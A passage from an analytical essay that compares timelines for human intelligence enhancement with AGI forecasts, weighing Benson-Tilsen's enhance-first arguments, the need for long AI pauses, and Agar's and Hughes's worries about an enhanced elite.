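Stronger methods for adults might not be quick either. Benson-Tilsen thinks they would take decades without an enormous, well-funded programme, because nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much more intelligent. Today's brain implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a million or more are necessary. Reaching that number would take at least two tenfold increases, and he expects each to take several years. If each took four years, the device would be ready in about 2034. Surgeons would then have to show that it was safe in patients before they could justify trying it in healthy people.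 Even if the implant worked, a volunteer might need months or years to learn to think in new ways.

### Months, years and generations

The two routes also differ in how quickly researchers find out whether an idea works. An AI company can train a model, test it within days and use the results in the next one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July. Developers can also try thousands of smaller changes between releases and discard the ones that fail.

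An implant trial takes years. In the study by Card and colleagues, surgeons operated on the man in 2023, and the account of his long-term use appeared in 2026. Each volunteer provides one result, and a better electrode usually requires another operation. In enhancement trials, gains would also be hard to track by retesting the same person, because scores improve with practice. Anim
 studies are little help, because no animal test measures intelligence in a way that carries over to people.

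A genetic change takes a generation. Researchers could measure a child's abilities at school age, but they would need at least twenty years to learn whether the child had become an unusually good scientist.

Suppose each cycle improves a method by 10%, and a cycle lasts six months for AI models, three years for implants and twenty years for genomes. Over twenty years, AI developers would complete 40 cycles and improve their method 45-fold. Implant makers would complete six cycles and improve theirs by 77%, and geneticists would complete one and improve theirs by 10%. The 10% is arbitrary, and real progress isn't so regular, but a large difference in cycle length will usually outweigh a moderate difference in the gain per cycle.

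Benson-Tilsen disputes the last of these comparisons. He argues that geneticists don't need to wait for enhanced children to grow up, because billions of living people have already provided the data on which variants are associated with intelligence. The remaining problems concern cells, and laboratories can test ideas about cells in weeks or months, often in animals. On this view, researchers can test ideas faster in genetics than in work on adult brains, where they need human volunteers to find out whether a method works.

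His argument is convincing for changes that keep a child within the existing human range, but much weaker for the people he wants to create, because existing data can't show how a brain so far outside that range would develop. Chicken breeders discovered their birds' weak legs and heart problems only after raising them. A cautious programme would make a moderate change, wait for the children to grow up and then go further, which brings back the twenty-year cycle.

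### How far to trust the dates

Forecasters of AGI have plenty of data and can revise their dates within weeks of new evidence. But too few AGI forecasts have come true or failed to show which forecasters are right about half the time when they give a 50% chance. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and study the same data still reach very different dates.

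Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is good evidence only if the forecasters worked independently. The revisions of November 2026 mostly followed a single, heavily redacted report about one company, so they don't provide separate reasons to believe that report.

A median also doesn't show how long the wait could be. In Benson-Tilsen's example, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. The median wait is then under 14 years, but there is still about a 13% chance of no AGI after 40 years. Someone who held this view could give a median date around 2040 and still take both 2028 and 2066 seriously.

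The enhancement schedule is more reliable about how long children take to grow up than about when the methods will be ready. A child conceived next year won't be an adult researcher in 2035. The forecasts for developing the methods are much less reliable than those for AGI, because they come from a handful of people, many of whom sell the technology or campaign for it, and no independent panel has checked them. The mid-2040s are therefore a firm earliest date for genetically enhanced researchers, but there is no latest date, because the stronger methods might never work in people or governments might never allow them.

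## Whether people could be enhanced before machines surpass them

Some people who favour human enhancement accept that machines are the faster route. They argue that if it is dangerous to build a machine more intelligent than any person, people should become more capable before anyone tries, which means slowing AI down or making better use of the time left.

### The case for enhancing people first

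In a 2014 article for The Conversation, under the heading "Competent humans first, please", Bostrom suggested that perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence was to first improve human biology, for example by genetic engineering, and the institutions that help people act wisely together. He expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science, which would bring forward the day when machines overtook them. He still thought enhancement was worthwhile, because more competent people would be in charge when that happened.

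He worried most that developers might succeed without understanding what they had built. He preferred designs whose behaviour someone could prove theorems about, and disliked methods that substitute huge amounts of computing power for insight. The way companies now train neural networks is much closer to what he wanted to avoid.

Yudkowsky's version starts with a halt to AI development. Benson-Tilsen reports in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) that Yudkowsky sees human intelligence amplification (HIA) as a main way to escape the danger from AI, perhaps the main one, once the world has more time. He hopes that much more intelligent people could solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intended.

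The shortest of Benson-Tilsen's own arguments applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 for judging whether a change is an improvement. Benson-Tilsen thinks that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It would be a remarkable coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. He says this isn't really a proof, and its first step is doubtful in the case of AI. If everyone's IQ were 30 points lower, people might not manage to build AGI for centuries.

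He also argues that enhancement would weaken the motive for building AGI. Companies justify building it by promising cures, cheap energy and new science. If millions of human geniuses were already providing these, the risk would be harder to defend. This may be true, but the geniuses would have to exist before AGI does. He concedes in his later *FAQ* that the effect is presumably not very large, because many developers want money, power or status.

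His best argument is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He thinks AI is similar. Developers who only want a powerful system can learn from repeated failures, while those who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt. Work that has to succeed the first time depends more on understanding and less on trial and error, so extra intelligence should help it more.

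The enhance-first conclusion depends on several premises:

- People of today's ability would probably fail to make superintelligence safe. If alignment turns out to be fairly easy, there is little reason to wait.
- Enough time is available, either because AGI is a long way off or because governments can hold it back.
- Enhancement can produce large gains, and in judgement and originality as well as test scores.
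- More intelligent people would speed up work on safety by more than they sped up dangerous AI.
- Enhanced people would still share enough of everyone else's interests to be trusted with the decision.

### A small grant round

In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises on charitable grants, announced a funding round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The round had an estimated $2 million to $4 million, about a tenth of the $20 million to $40 million the fund planned to distribute across all its rounds that year. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

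The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Tallinn is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so profits from building machines may be helping to pay for enhancing people. Shapira was a recommender for the fund's main round.

The round covers technical research on enhancement and philosophical research on how people should use it, without restricting applicants to particular methods. Benson-Tilsen was one of its recommenders but did not have the final say. He mostly listed genetic methods among his own interests, including the chemical marks on DNA in eggs and sperm, ways of moving whole chromosomes, and cell engineering. He also listed brain implants, gene editing in adult brains, and drugs that might return neurons to a more childlike state. He was reluctant to support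 brain emulation, mainly because he considers it dangerous.

The fund hopes that enhancement will let people "keep pace with AI", which Bostrom said it couldn't do. Its budget is also tiny for that purpose. One estimate in the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that powerful genetic methods might be technically ready in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding. The whole funding round would supply at most 2% of the lower figure.

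### Decades of delay

The most obvious objection is that there isn't time. Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" against AI risk if AGI arrives within 15 years. The sooner AGI would otherwise arrive, the longer society would have to hold AI back. The table uses the earlier dates for the first adult researchers: 2046 to 2051 for children selected as embryos today, and 2056 to 2061 for repeated selection in the laboratory, if that takes ten years to develop.

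| AGI would otherwise arrive in | Delay needed for embryo selection | Delay needed for repeated selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 (close to the AI Futures Project's forecast) | 18 to 23 years | 28 to 33 years |
| 2032 (Metaculus) | 14 to 19 years | 24 to 29 years |
| 2042 (AI Impacts, every task) | 4 to 9 years | 14 to 19 years |
| 2050 (median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | up to 1 year | 6 to 11 years |

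After these delays, the first enhanced people would only be starting their careers, and they would need years more to solve a problem no one else has solved. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected a much longer wait, because a cautious society would let one slightly modified generation grow up before modifying the next more strongly. His rough guess was 50 years.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for a delay of a year or two. In the table, that would be enough only if AGI were otherwise due in 2050, and only for ordinary embryo selection, which the companies themselves estimate adds about 7 IQ points. On the shorter forecasts, the proposal needs a delay about ten times as long.

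Governments might not be able to enforce such a long delay. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up methods that already work, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Red research needs large data centres, whose chips and power supply inspectors can detect, while Blue research needs only ordinary computers and people who talk to each other. A ban on large training runs could therefore hold for years while researchers found ideas that made AGI cheaper to build.

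Benson-Tilsen uses this to argue for starting now. He compares a pause to bailing out a leaking boat, which is worthwhile only if someone is also patching the hull. A pause with no plan for what comes after only postpones the problem, and he considers enhancement one of the few plans that might end it. He also thinks the enhancement field is so small that a new recruit could do more good as its third member than as the 3,000th person in AI safety.

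His other reply is that nobody should be certain that AGI is close. Take his example of a 5% chance of AGI each year, and suppose that enhanced people will end the danger as soon as they are ready. Making them ready in 40 years instead of 50 prevents disaster if AGI would have arrived in between. The chance of that is

$$0.95^{40} - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.129 - 0.077 = 0.052$$

or about 5%. With a 10% chance each year, it falls to about 1%, which he still considers very valuable. But it keeps falling quickly. At 20% a year, which gives a median wait of about three years, the benefit is about 0.01%. The result also depends on the generous assumption that enhanced people will certainly succeed.

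By the same method, if enhanced researchers are 20 years away and AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the researchers have a 36% chance of being ready first. A two-year pause in AGI development raises that chance to 40%. A short pause would therefore help the proposal a little, mainly in cases where AGI was going to be late anyway.

### Smarter people would also build AI faster

Bostrom accepted that enhancement would speed up AI but thought the benefits outweighed this. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen takes the objection further than most of his critics do, listing every reason he can think of that his own project might do harm. He doesn't endorse all of them, but says some give him "real pause".

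Enhancing people could speed up both the building of AGI and alignment, the work of learning how to make it safe. Suppose that at today's pace AGI is 20 years away and alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, AGI takes 10 years and alignment takes 20. AGI still arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, and the resulting disaster happens ten years sooner. In this example, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AGI for alignment to be solved first.

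There are reasons to expect enhancing people to help alignment more than it speeds up AI. AI developers can run many experiments at once, see which ones work and combine the results. Alignment researchers can't yet test their ideas on the superintelligent systems that concern them most, and much of their progress comes from finding out why a proposed solution fails. Many fairly intelligent people can therefore speed up AI, while alignment may need a few extraordinary ones with unusual patience and caution. Benson-Tilsen's surgeon example shows that good outcomes need more understanding, but not that people who gain it will choose to work toward those outcomes.

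He does hope that smarter AI developers would recognise the danger and stop. But a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of living people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on AI risk. The commenter concluded that intelligence does little for strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly. Many of those people may never have examined the subject, or examined it and disagreed. Even so, the example gives reason to doubt that a higher IQ would be enough to change what people choose to do.

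Benson-Tilsen replies that persuading intelligent people to work on the right problems is a hard problem too, so solving it may also require more intelligence. But he could give the same reply to almost any evidence that intelligence isn't helping. He also thinks society should work out how to strengthen other qualities, including through better parenting. This reply is more convincing, though it makes the proposal depend on something other than enhancing intelligence.

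### Weak methods now or strong methods later

A more modest method might be ready sooner, especially if it worked on adults. Benson-Tilsen answers that most of the benefit comes from large gains. He calls a method weak if it adds less than 15 IQ points and strong if it adds more than about 38. His calculation compares how many more people would have an IQ of at least 160:

| Method | Gain | Share of people who use it | People with an IQ of at least 160 |
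|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7.5 points | 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| Strong | 45 points | 1% | about 50 times as many |

The strong method has a far larger effect with a tenth as many users because only about one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or more, while one in six has an IQ of at least 115 and could reach 160 with a gain of 45 points.

The comparison assumes that each method works equally well on everyone, but in the trials described earlier the most capable people tended to gain least. This is probably a bigger problem for the weak method, because it needs users who are already close to 160. Benson-Tilsen also argues that most easy methods only seem to raise intelligence. Many improve alertness or mood instead, and combining two stimulants doesn't double the benefit. He thinks a method that really raised general ability a little could probably be developed to raise it a lot, but he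 says he isn't very confident about this and that one good counterexample could overturn it.

His answer works only if the strong method has time to matter. Fifty times as many geniuses in 2060 would come too late to affect an AI built in 2030. If AI is coming soon, a weak method that worked on adults now could be the better choice, but stimulants and memory training are too weak. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave genetics to join a project to enhance adults if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

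### How each route speeds the other

AI is already helping with some of the science behind enhancement. It did most of the tracing in the map of the fruit fly's brain, and it could help biologists learn how to turn stem cells into healthy eggs and sperm. If AI cut the assumed ten years of laboratory development to two, the first adults produced by repeated selection would be ready to do research in 2048 to 2053 instead of 2056 to 2061. AI could save at most ten years, because the children would still have to grow up.

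Research on enhancing people could also help developers build AI, because discoveries about the brain could inform their designs. Bostrom thought that attempts to emulate a brain would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before they produced even a crude emulation. Neuroscience could therefore bring AI sooner, which is a risk for anyone who wants people enhanced first. Embryo selection mostly avoids this risk, because it doesn't require anyone to understand what the genes do in the brain.

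AI can contribute to genetics immediately, so nearly all the help will go from machines to people until the first genetically enhanced researchers grow up.

Some people would therefore reverse the order and build a safe AI first, then ask it to work out how to enhance people. A superintelligence might find methods for adults that nobody has thought of, which would remove the twenty-year wait. But developers would have to make the AI safe without help from enhanced people, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen doubt they can do. If developers can do it, enhancing people is no longer necessary for safety, though people may still want it for other reasons.

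As a compromise, governments could stop companies from training more powerful systems while letting biologists keep using the existing ones. That would preserve some of the help from AI during the pause, but the pause would still last for decades.

### An enhanced elite

Vinge worried in 1993 that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans evolved to compete, sometimes lethally, he thought a machine designed from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human.

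Benson-Tilsen replies that enhancement should be made available to everyone. Most people don't want anyone to take reckless risks, and he argues that a technology that empowers this majority also helps it restrain the few who do. But genetic methods can't enhance anyone who is already alive. Even if every parent could use them for free from tomorrow, the first enhanced adults would live among billions of people who never had the chance. Wide access would give the enhanced group more varied backgrounds, but it wouldn't prevent such a group from existing.

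*HIA and X-risk part 2* also considers what might go wrong inside the group. Its members might know each other well, make the same mistakes and correct each other too rarely. Other people might trust them too much. The members could then persuade society to let them build AGI, wrongly believing that they could control it.

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar raised a deeper version of this fear in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*. He argued that people's values depend on the kind of beings they are, so humans have no reason to want abilities that would turn them into something else. He also thought radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. Even if the enhanced people meant well, ordinary people would live under a power they couldn't understand. Penguin Random House's summary of the book describes the danger as "tyranny of posthumans over humans".

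Agar's four main opponents in the book were Kurzweil, Bostrom, the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, and James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (October 2026), Hughes writes that Agar had a good argument but wrongly applied it to posthumans. He argues that human enhancement arrives gradually, as glasses, vaccines and cochlear implants. A woman with a brain implant for dementia is still somebody's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and falls ill. Democracies can regulate such medicine and distribute it fairly.

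Hughes thinks Agar's description fits superintelligent machines much better. Their minds could differ from human minds far more than any enhanced person's would, and their makers admit they don't understand these machines. He therefore wants what he calls a conservative immigration policy for machines, in which a democratic state examines each new kind of mind and expands its rights as it earns trust. He doesn't exclude machines permanently, because he bases moral status on sentience and personhood, not on species.

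Agar had already answered part of this in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), arguing that people can reasonably resist a change even if it happens gradually. With dementia, for example, a slow decline is no more welcome than a sudden one. So enhancing people in small steps doesn't show that the result is acceptable. Machines have also improved in steps, from one model to the next, and that doesn't reassure Hughes. Hughes's better point is that an enhanced person keeps a human body, a family and a place in society.

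That point is convincing for glasses, implants and a few extra IQ points, but the enhance-first proposal requires much larger enhancements. Benson-Tilsen wants people far enough above the current range to solve problems nobody alive can, and he acknowledges that society would find it harder to understand them, correct them or notice when they were deceiving it. Hughes's defence of gradual enhancement therefore covers the kind that would help least with superintelligence. An enhancement strong enough to change the outcome would also raise Agar's question of whether ordinary people could still govern those who had it.
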